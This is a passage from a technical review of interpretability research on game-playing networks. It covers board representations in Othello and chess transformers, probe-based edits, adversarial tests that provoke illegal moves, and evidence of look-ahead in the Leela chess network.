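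The amount of data is another possible cause. The random-game network was trained on about 180 times as many games, and Vafa and colleagues did not compare networks trained on equal numbers. Yuan and Søgaard did use equal numbers, but they tested each model on the kind of game it had learned from. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to run the compression and detour tests on networks trained on equally many games of each kind.

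### What a network carries over to new tasks

A network can give the same legal moves after two openings but store the openings differently. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such differences by training networks on new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, which applied to every opening that reaches that board. They then fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples and recorded its answers on other openings, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the network learns in terms of boards, it should give the same answer for any two openings that reach the same board.

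For a network $\hat m_D$ fine-tuned on dataset $D$, with $\phi(x)$ as the board after moves $x$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr).$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats the same board as the same, and D-IB measures whether it separates different boards. Two different boards get the same random label half the time, so the researchers rescaled the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. They used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, so a network cannot succeed just by recognising which moves occurred.

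The table compares networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained ones. The last two columns split the trained networks' D-IB by whether the two different boards have the same legal moves.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
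| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer treat the same board more consistently, and it made the transformer more likely to confuse different boards. The other four architectures could in principle replay the game one move at a time, but they did not score higher than the transformer on R-IB.

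Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group boards by their legal moves, as a network might with the openings C5 and D6. In the last two columns, every network was more likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves, which supports this proposal. When they fine-tuned Mamba networks to output the board itself, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

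However, this grouping explains only a small part of the low scores. If the transformer grouped boards only by their legal moves, its D-IB for boards with different legal moves should be close to 1, but it was 0.625. That is almost the same as its overall score, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare in the test.

The scores also depend heavily on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples instead of 500, the transformer's R-IB rises from 0.578 to 0.862 and its D-IB falls from 0.853 to 0.363. An untrained transformer matches or beats the trained one on both measures. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that the trained network lacks a coherent representation of the board.

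Other results in the same paper show that Othello training does help with new tasks about the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more discs from 75% to 96%, and at judging whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half from 86% to 97%. The paper's published figures imply that networks with higher combined inductive-bias scores were less accurate on such tasks. This negative correlation is largely due to one untrained RNN with an extreme score. Vafa and colleagues instead report that networks with better scores did better, but they give the correlations between combined score and accuracy, of up to 0.96, without a sign.

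These results are compatible with the random-game network's high compression score. The 2024 tests examine the moves a network predicts, while the 2025 test examines what it learns from a few arbitrary labels. A network could use the board to predict moves and still keep traces of the order of play, which fine-tuning could draw on.

### One network with several sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, a single list of moves can stand for two different boards. The study trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games, with 20 million examples of each and no label to identify the rules. It combined standard Othello with three variants:

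- *NoMidFlip* flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line, so it differs from standard Othello only when a line contains at least three.
- *DelFlank* starts from a different position, lets players place discs next to their own, and removes captured discs instead of flipping them.
- *Iago* has standard rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

The networks largely reused one representation of the board. In the network trained on standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank the similarity was about 0.67, but rotating one set of directions to align with the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. Aligning random directions the same way gave only 0.68. Probes trained on one game could also be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as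 well as that game's own probes.

For Iago, the similarity was 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after. The researchers then fed standard games into the mixed network and applied a single rotation to its activations. Applying the rotation at any of the first seven layers made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The structure of the board representation therefore doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

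A shared representation is not enough when a list of moves is legal under both sets of rules but leads to different boards. If $B_g$ is the board under rules $g$, the best prediction is a weighted mixture:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x \in V(B_g)]}{|V(B_g)|}.$$

In the network for standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the fourth layer's MLP adds a signal almost only on squares where the two boards differ. The signal's strength on each square has a correlation of 0.975 with how often that square differs between the games. An attention head in the fifth layer then passes the information on.

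The researchers tested this mechanism on moves that were legal under only one set of rules. Moves legal only in standard Othello normally received 48% of the probability the model gave to such moves. Steering the mechanism towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering a different head in the fifth layer had no effect. Ablating the mechanism reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only under the wrong rules from 0.01% to 1.15%.

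The network for standard Othello and DelFlank handles ambiguity differently. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random DelFlank game almost never remains legal in standard Othello after about 12 moves. On longer sequences that are legal in both, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. The network seems to classify the game as standard Othello early and then represent the DelFlank board less accurately. Steering the network towards DelFlank at the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, whereas steering at the fifth layer barely changed the network's moves.

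This fits Brodjian and colleagues' explanation that networks keep the distinctions their predictions require. But *MetaOthello* trained each network only once, always on equal mixtures of two games. It also did not run the compression test, so a board representation shared between games does not show that two orders of play produce the same internal state.

### When a move breaks the rules

*From States to Dynamics* studied how Othello-GPT's activations change from move to move. Its first test used 1,000 positions, each with one legal move that flips exactly one disc and another that leaves that disc alone. A probe's score for who owned the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, so the represented board changed as the flipping rule requires.

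To study violations, the researchers replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and kept the other moves unchanged. The paper's probes for legality need labelled examples, but its detector, which measures how far the activation $z_t$ moves at each turn, does not. It compares each step with legal games at the same stage:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert_2, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

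Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step length in legal games. Steps shorter than usual give a higher $g_t$. The detector averages $g_t$ over the suspect move and the next three, then subtracts the average over the four moves before it.

Overall, the detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time. The rate was 76% for illegal moves that capture nothing and 60% for moves on occupied squares. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, the detector flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones.

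Moves on occupied squares were also the hardest class for the labelled probe. This is surprising, since Othello-GPT's first layer already computes which squares are occupied, long before the network represents the board accurately. How easily a violation can be detected therefore seems to depend on more than how well the network represents the relevant fact. The paper did not alter the activations to test whether step length affects the network's predictions, so short steps may be only a side effect of input unlike the training data.

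## Chess models that read only lists of moves

The board is easier to track in chess than in Othello, but the legal moves are harder to find. A chess move usually changes only two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it lands on, and no piece changes colour. A network can work out what stands on a square by tracing one piece back to its starting square. But a move's legality depends on the type of piece, what blocks its path, and whether the move would leave the player's own king under attack. The right to castle also depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, which the positions of the pieces don't show.

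### Asking a network where its pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, a year before Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 high-quality games, writing each move as a start square and an end square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation lets researchers test the network without a probe. If the list of moves stops after "f1", the network can reliably complete the move only if it has information about which piece is on f1 and what stands in its way.

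In positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, the network completed the move legally 97.7% of the time when prompted with the piece the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when prompted with another movable piece. When trained on only 15,000 games, it did so 74.0% and 65.5% of the time.

Predicting a legal end square requires knowing both the board position and the rules. To test board tracking more directly, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a version of the model on games in which a small share of the moves were preceded by a letter for the piece type. Given a game and the letter "N", this model had to predict the start square of a knight. When trained on the full training set, it predicted a correct square every time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types.

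The networks also made fewer legal completions when the researchers limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. The rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for a network trained on 50,000 games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% for one trained on the full training set. This is expected if the networks track pieces through the list of moves, since many pieces last moved before that window.

### Reading and editing Karvonen's networks

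Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of the board inside chess-playing networks. Earlier attempts to edit the board representation in the Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games. Karvonen therefore used 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many, to train two networks. They had 8 and 16 layers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, and read games one character at a time in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

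The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. That level is rated about 1300 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from those in the training data by the 20th move, so neither network was replaying games from memory.

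If errors were independent, a network with a legal-move rate of 99.8% would still make at least one illegal move in about 10% of games in which it made 50 moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which compares newer chess language models with Karvonen's largest, uses a stricter measure, the share of games against Stockfish that a model finishes without any illegal move.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. Their best accuracy was 99.1% in the smaller network, after the sixth layer, and 99.6% in the larger one, after the twelfth. On networks with random weights, the best was about 75%. The deeper network took twice as many layers to reach a similar accuracy, although Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

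To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream at several layers. If the edit worked, the network's next moves should have been legal on a board without the piece. Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions:

| Network | Legal on the edited board (%) | Legal on the original board (%) |
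|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, edit | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, edit | 90.4 | 81.8 |

The figures in the first column would also rise if the edit only made the network less likely to move the piece, even if the network still treated the square as occupied. But the moves would then also be legal on the original board. In the larger network, legality after the edit was 6.6 percentage points higher on the edited board than on the original one, so at least 6.6% of the moves, including moves onto the emptied square, were possible only if the piece had gone. The edit therefore changed the board that the network used, though less cleanly than in Othello. About 8% of the moves were still illegal, and Karvonen found that removing one pawn also made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

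### Player skill

Representing the players' skill can help a chess network predict moves in human games, whereas random Othello games contain no information about skill. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. Unlike the board probes, the skill probes were most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network estimates skill in parallel with working out the board and the possible moves, and that this estimate then affects which move it predicts.

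Karvonen subtracted the average activation in games between weak players from the average in games between strong ones. Adding or subtracting this difference changed how well the networks did against Stockfish over 5,000 games:

| Network and starting position | No edit (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
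| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The largest gains came after random openings. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, so the network was probably predicting the moves of players who would get into such positions. If so, part of its poor play was a reasonable prediction of how weak players move, and it was able to play better than it did. This cannot explain illegal moves, because weak players' games in the training data are legal too.

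### Soundness and an opponent that provokes errors

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by András Balogh and Márk Jelasity, asks whether any legal game can make a chess network break the rules. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a list of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move the network chooses. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

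A single counterexample disproves soundness. Soundness doesn't require the network to give every legal move a reasonable probability, so it needs no threshold like the one in the compression and distinction tests for Othello. There is also a theoretical reason to ask only for soundness, since no method can always learn the exact set of valid sequences from examples alone, even for quite simple languages, but a method can learn to produce only valid ones under reasonable assumptions.

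Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 GPT-2 models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six datasets. Three datasets contain random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The last two come from Karvonen's work. No game is longer than 150 moves.

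They trained four networks on each dataset, one for each objective. The first objective is the standard one, predicting the next token. The second is to give equal probability to every legal option. At the start of a game, White can move eight pawns and two knights, so each of those ten start squares should get a probability of 1/10. Once a piece is chosen, each of its two possible end squares should get 1/2. This objective teaches the rules directly, since a legal blunder counts as much as a good move. The other two objectives combine each of the first two with a linear board probe, which is trained jointly with the network.

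On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black against an adversary that made only legal moves. The games started from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from the training data, and the network always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

The strongest adversary is the illegal-move oracle. If $M(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $b$ after $s$, the oracle chooses

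$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\;\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

In other words, it tries every legal move for White, finds the most probable illegal reply to each, and plays the move for which that reply is most probable. Suppose the game has begun e2e4, d7d5, so that White's pawn on e4 and Black's pawn on d5 can capture each other. The table shows three of White's options, with invented probabilities:

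| White's move | Most probable illegal reply | Probability | Most probable legal reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4d5, taking the pawn | d5e4, moving White's pawn | 0.001 | d8d5 | 0.80 |
| b1c3, developing a knight | d5c4, a diagonal pawn move to an empty square | 0.02 | d5e4 | 0.60 |
| f1b5, a check | d5e4, ignoring the check | 0.30 | c7c6 | 0.45 |

The oracle plays f1b5, which puts Black in check. Taking on e4 with d5e4 would normally be a natural move for Black, but it is now illegal because it leaves the king in check. The network's top choice is still the legal c7c6, so the game continues and the oracle repeats the calculation. If d5e4 had been more probable than c7c6, the attack would have succeeded. The oracle looks only one reply ahead and can miss an error, for instance when an illegal reply is the most probable but has a probability of only 0.2 because many other moves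 share the rest. Its success rate is therefore a lower limit on how often a legal opponent could provoke an error.

Balogh and Jelasity compared it with four other ways of choosing White's moves. The board-state oracle picks the move that makes the board probe most inaccurate. Another adversary, borrowed from Vafa and colleagues, picks the legal move the network ranks lowest. A third picks at random. In the mildest test, White plays the legal move the network ranks highest.

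### How often the networks break the rules

The illegal-move oracle succeeded in at least 97.2% of games against every network trained on random games. The next table gives its success rates against two networks trained to predict the next token. In the last column, the Lichess network starts after 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening.

| How White chooses | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, random opening |
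|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Random legal move | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Board-state oracle | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Network's lowest-ranked legal move | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Network's highest-ranked legal move | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The network trained on 10 million random games broke the rules in only 17% of games when it chose both sides' moves. That test corrects White's illegal choices; without the corrections, the figure was 26%. Self-play is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile opponent can do with legal moves.

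The Lichess network seems much sounder, but only in familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity think it stays close to the games it was trained on because it concentrates its probability on a few good moves. The Othello network trained on championship games had a similar weakness and often failed after a single detour, though it had far less training data.

Balogh and Jelasity count a success when the network breaks the rules, either by predicting an illegal move or by predicting the end of a game that isn't over. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move oracle caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. False endings also explain why the Lichess network did worse when it chose White's moves itself than when White's moves were random. When it chose them, false endings occurred in 21% of games and illegal moves in only 3%. About 70% of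 the Lichess games stop early, mostly because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw, so this network's false endings may be accurate predictions of what people do.

A second version of the oracle adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest. Its success rates against all 24 networks were:

| Training games | Next token | Next token with probe | All legal moves | All legal moves with probe |
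|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 million random | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 10 million random | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.911 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 million engine | 0.644 | 0.661 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 16 million Lichess | 0.481 | 0.417 | 0.951 | 0.947 |

Joint training with a probe made little difference for most networks. Training on all legal moves seems to make the engine and Lichess networks much worse, but this is partly because their games last longer. Against random moves, games with the ordinary Lichess network lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, compared with 132 for the network trained on all legal moves. The ordinary network probably checkmates a random opponent quickly, while the other does not favor good moves and therefore has more chances to make a mistake. On 10 million random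 games, where neither network learns to play well, training on all legal moves raised the average length of a game against the first oracle from 52 moves to 81. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that training on all legal moves helps networks learn the rules.

Many of the networks trained this way fail suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the networks do not use an abstract board independent of game length. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the move list, and the untrained vectors for later positions could disrupt even a correct computation. The LLaMA design, which encodes positions differently, can continue to make legal moves past move 150.

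Balogh and Jelasity (2026) repeated the whole experiment with LLaMA, so they released 48 networks in total in *chess-models*. The LLaMA networks were less sound overall. The illegal-move oracle succeeded in 66% of games against the LLaMA version trained to predict the next token of Lichess games.

### Whether the networks use the decoded board

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that the boards its probes decode have "no causal role" in next-token prediction in most of the networks. This appears to contradict the results of Karvonen's edits and the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed the predicted moves as expected.

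Balogh and Jelasity's probes, which read the last layer, classified 97.0% of squares correctly in the ordinary Lichess network. Joint training raised this to almost 100%, but the adversary still won nearly as often, so a network can encode the board almost perfectly in its last layer and still make illegal moves. Similarly, the board-state oracle made the probes less accurate, but against the networks trained on 10 million random games it caused fewer errors than random moves did.

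When this oracle did provoke an illegal move, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the move would have been legal on the decoded board, as it should be if the network had simply misread the position. This was true of only 14% of illegal moves for the network trained on 10 million random games and 19% for the Lichess network. With joint probes, the figures were 5% and 2%. (The paper's text describes these figures the other way round, but only this reading fits its argument.)

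Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients. One shows how the last layer's activation $x$ would have to change to alter the probe's error, and the other shows the same for the network's prediction error. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every network, with an average cosine distance of 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. They take this to mean that the two tasks use independent parts of the activation.

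This is weak evidence about cause. For a linear readout with weights $W$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = W^{\top}(p - y),$$

where $p$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. In a random game, the network's $p - y$ depends mostly on which legal move happened to come next. The probe's depends on which squares it reads badly. The two have no reason to point the same way, even if earlier layers used the board to compute the network's probabilities.

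None of these tests edits the board inside the network, as Karvonen did. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, where 41.0% of moves were legal on the altered board without any edit:

| Edited layer | Legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Editing Karvonen's network after the fifth layer worked almost as well as editing several layers, while editing it after the last layer did almost nothing. Someone who examined only the last layer would also have concluded that the network's representation of the board has hardly any effect on its moves. As in Othello, edits fail once the network has turned the board into scores for moves. The choice of layer therefore most likely explains the apparent contradiction.

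The probe's labels may also matter. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so each could use the mine/yours encoding. Balogh and Jelasity used one probe for both, with fixed labels for white and black pieces. If a chess network mainly uses the mine/yours encoding, their probe may depend on a secondary record of piece colour that has little effect on the network's moves, even if joint training can make the probe very accurate.

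Chess also gives a network more ways to choose an illegal move even when it represents the board correctly. Two kinds of error were among the most common in every network. One was trying to move a piece that could not move, for example because the player had to answer a check. The other was a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. The only errors that clearly imply a mistake about the board are moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. A move that ignores a check would also be illegal on the decoded board, so it would count towards Balogh and Jelasity's evidence against that board having a causal role, even if the network had used the board and applied the rules badly.

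The two kinds of experiment also cover different positions. Karvonen's edits test how a network's internal board affects its moves in ordinary games, while the adversary searches for positions in which a network fails. A network could use its internal board in most games and still fail in positions that an adversary can find. Karvonen's results are more direct causal evidence, but they come from two networks that read a different notation. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the middle layers of their networks, so it is still unknown whether those networks use an internal board there.

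## Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Unlike the chess networks discussed so far, Leela receives the current position as input, so researchers can search its activations for future moves. Jenner and colleagues found signs of such moves in difficult puzzles and showed that Leela's choice of move depends on them. Critics reply that a network that had memorized tactical patterns well enough would produce the same results.

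### From a board to a move

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers. Leela relies unusually heavily on attention, since each layer has 24 attention heads (360 in all) but only 1,024 MLP neurons, where a typical transformer of this width would have 3,072.

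The input records which of 12 kinds of piece stands on each square, along with castling rights and similar facts. It labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's and turns the board to face the player about to move, so Leela doesn't have to learn the mine/yours encoding as Othello-GPT did. Each square also comes with a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The original network also takes the seven previous positions as input. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions without inventing a matching history, so they fine-tuned the network to work without the previous positions. It played as well as before.

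At the end of the network, Leela computes a logit for every move from only two squares, the source $s$ that the piece leaves and the target $t$ where it lands:

$$\ell_{s \to t} = f(h_s)^{\top} g(h_t).$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final activations on the two squares, and $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. The program then gives every illegal move a probability of zero. Anything that affects Leela's choice must therefore reach the source or target square of some legal move by the last layer. This led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesize that if Leela represents future moves, it may store them on those moves' source and target squares.

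Leela's training gives it a reason to look ahead. The complete engine explores a tree of possible continuations. The policy network suggests which moves to try, and a value head, which shares the same 15 layers, estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in each position that the search reaches. The search visits promising moves more often. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, the policy learns to match the shares of these visits. If the search visits move $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times and the network gives it probability $p(a)$, the loss is

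$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \log p(a).$$

The visits came from searches by an earlier network, so a single pass through Leela has to predict the result of a search that typically examines hundreds of positions. Representing future moves would help, but so would recognizing patterns on the current board that tend to predict what the search will find.

### Playing strength without search

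A Lichess bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games, which is below the best human players and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network from Jenner and colleagues' study as a Lichess bot, and it got lower ratings of 2306 in bullet, 2237 in rapid and 2099 in blitz. Their bot sampled its first five moves from the network's probabilities to vary the openings, which may explain part of the difference.

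Tournaments between programs allow a more direct comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and the transformer played at grandmaster level without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two Leela networks, which were Leela-CF, a newer transformer with 191 million parameters, and an older convolutional network. The first row of the table comes from Sandmann and colleagues and the others from Monroe and colleagues. Both teams tied their ratings to DeepMind's published ones and used the same 10,000 puzzles, so the rows are roughly comparable.

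| Network | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, as Jenner and colleagues studied it | Highest policy probability | 2268 | 88.6 |
| Older convolutional Leela network | Highest policy probability | 2096 | 82.1 |
| DeepMind's 270M network | Best predicted outcome | 2299 | 94.2 |
| Leela-CF | Highest policy probability | 2374 | 93.5 |
| Leela-CF | Best predicted outcome | 2466 | 97.2 |

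To find the move with the best predicted outcome, a program has to run the network about 20 times on average, once on the position after each legal move, so it looks one move ahead outside the network. Lc0 (2024), the volunteer project that develops Leela, estimates that this makes a network about 150 Elo points stronger at puzzles than its policy alone. Jenner and colleagues' main results concern the policy after a single pass, without this extra look-ahead.

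### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White checks the black king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the file in front of the king, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. White loses the knight for nothing unless the rook can then reach h4, so a person would normally find the rook move before playing the knight move.

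Many tactics are much easier to recognise at sight. Jenner and colleagues' early experiments on ordinary puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, which they attribute to puzzles that a network can solve by matching patterns. They therefore started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known principal variation (the best sequence of moves for both sides) of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

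- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gives each of the solver's moves at least 50% when it reaches the position in question.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply is easy to predict.

The results became clearer once the researchers removed the puzzles that the small network could solve. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Leela's success on these puzzles must come from something that the small network lacks or does much less well.

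Because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, they also knew which future moves to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may represent any of many wrong lines. This selection doesn't make the argument circular, since the filters use only the outputs of the two networks, and Jenner and colleagues did not adjust them in response to their experiments. But the findings apply to a small and unusual set of positions. Jenner and colleagues report informally that the same mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

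### The square where the rook will land

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer works. A large change to the position would alter activations throughout the network and reveal little about look-ahead. An obvious change, such as adding a pawn that attacks g6, would affect even simple heuristics. They again used the small network to find a subtler change.

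For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly reduced the small network's. They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these might just offer a more attractive move. Of the rest, they chose the one that changed the small network's probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the chosen change puts a piece on h6, which blocks the rook's check and prevents the mate but leaves the knight, g6 and h4 unchanged.

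They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the damage by the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

In the early layers, patching h6 does the most damage because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it is g6, which the output layer reads directly. The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. In layer 10 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 14), patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averages only 0.55.

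The effect of a given loss on the probability depends on where the probability starts:

| Loss in log odds | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% | Starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% | 96% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% | 94% |

A loss of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6. This is enough to change Leela's choice in a close decision, but when Leela is almost certain, the winning move is still by far the most probable.

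The selection of altered positions guarantees that they contain a difference that affects Leela, and it probably favours differences that spoil a later move, but it does not determine where Leela stores this information. The network could have stored it on h6, on the king's square or directly on g6. Its tendency to store it where the third move will land is therefore a real finding, which Jenner and colleagues' hypothesis predicted.

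The patched information also affects Leela's estimate of its winning chances. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions with the value head, which produces this estimate, and found broadly the same pattern as for the choice of move. One would expect this if the shared layers compute whether the combination succeeds and the policy and value heads both use the result.

### A head that connects the two moves

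The information on h4 can favour the knight move only if it reaches the knight's current square or g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target (from h4 to g6 in the example). If every weight were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

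Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight to zero, leaving the network's other roughly 1.5 million attention weights unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, since the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target matters more after layer 12.

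The paper describes L12H12 as moving information "backward in time". Leela processes all the squares together, so the phrase refers only to the order in which the moves would be played. The experiment is strong evidence that this connection matters in some puzzles. In most of the others, the loss was below 1.5, so Leela must either send the information by other routes as well or solve the puzzle without it.

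### Heads that follow the pieces

If Leela's look-ahead includes a rook on h4, it also has to compute what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns to find heads that follow the moves of one kind of piece. They found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the network. They left out kings, because few puzzles begin with a king move, and pawns, because they capture differently from how they move. There seemed to be only a handful of queen heads, perhaps because Leela combines rook and bishop heads for queens.

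To test what these heads contribute, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking every connection from h4 in the rook heads, except the one to d4, where the rook now stands. Leela could still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have difficulty working out its effects. They used puzzles with more than three moves, so that there were later moves left to work out.

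In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The comparison with other pieces rules out the possibility that any interference with an important square would do equal damage.

Of the attention results, this one most strongly suggests look-ahead. No rook stands on h4 in the input, yet Leela depends on connections that follow a rook's lines from h4. But a network could use these connections without representing a rook there. For example, it might gather the conditions for mate on the king's square, h8. One condition is whether h4 is available, and a rook head can carry that information up the file.

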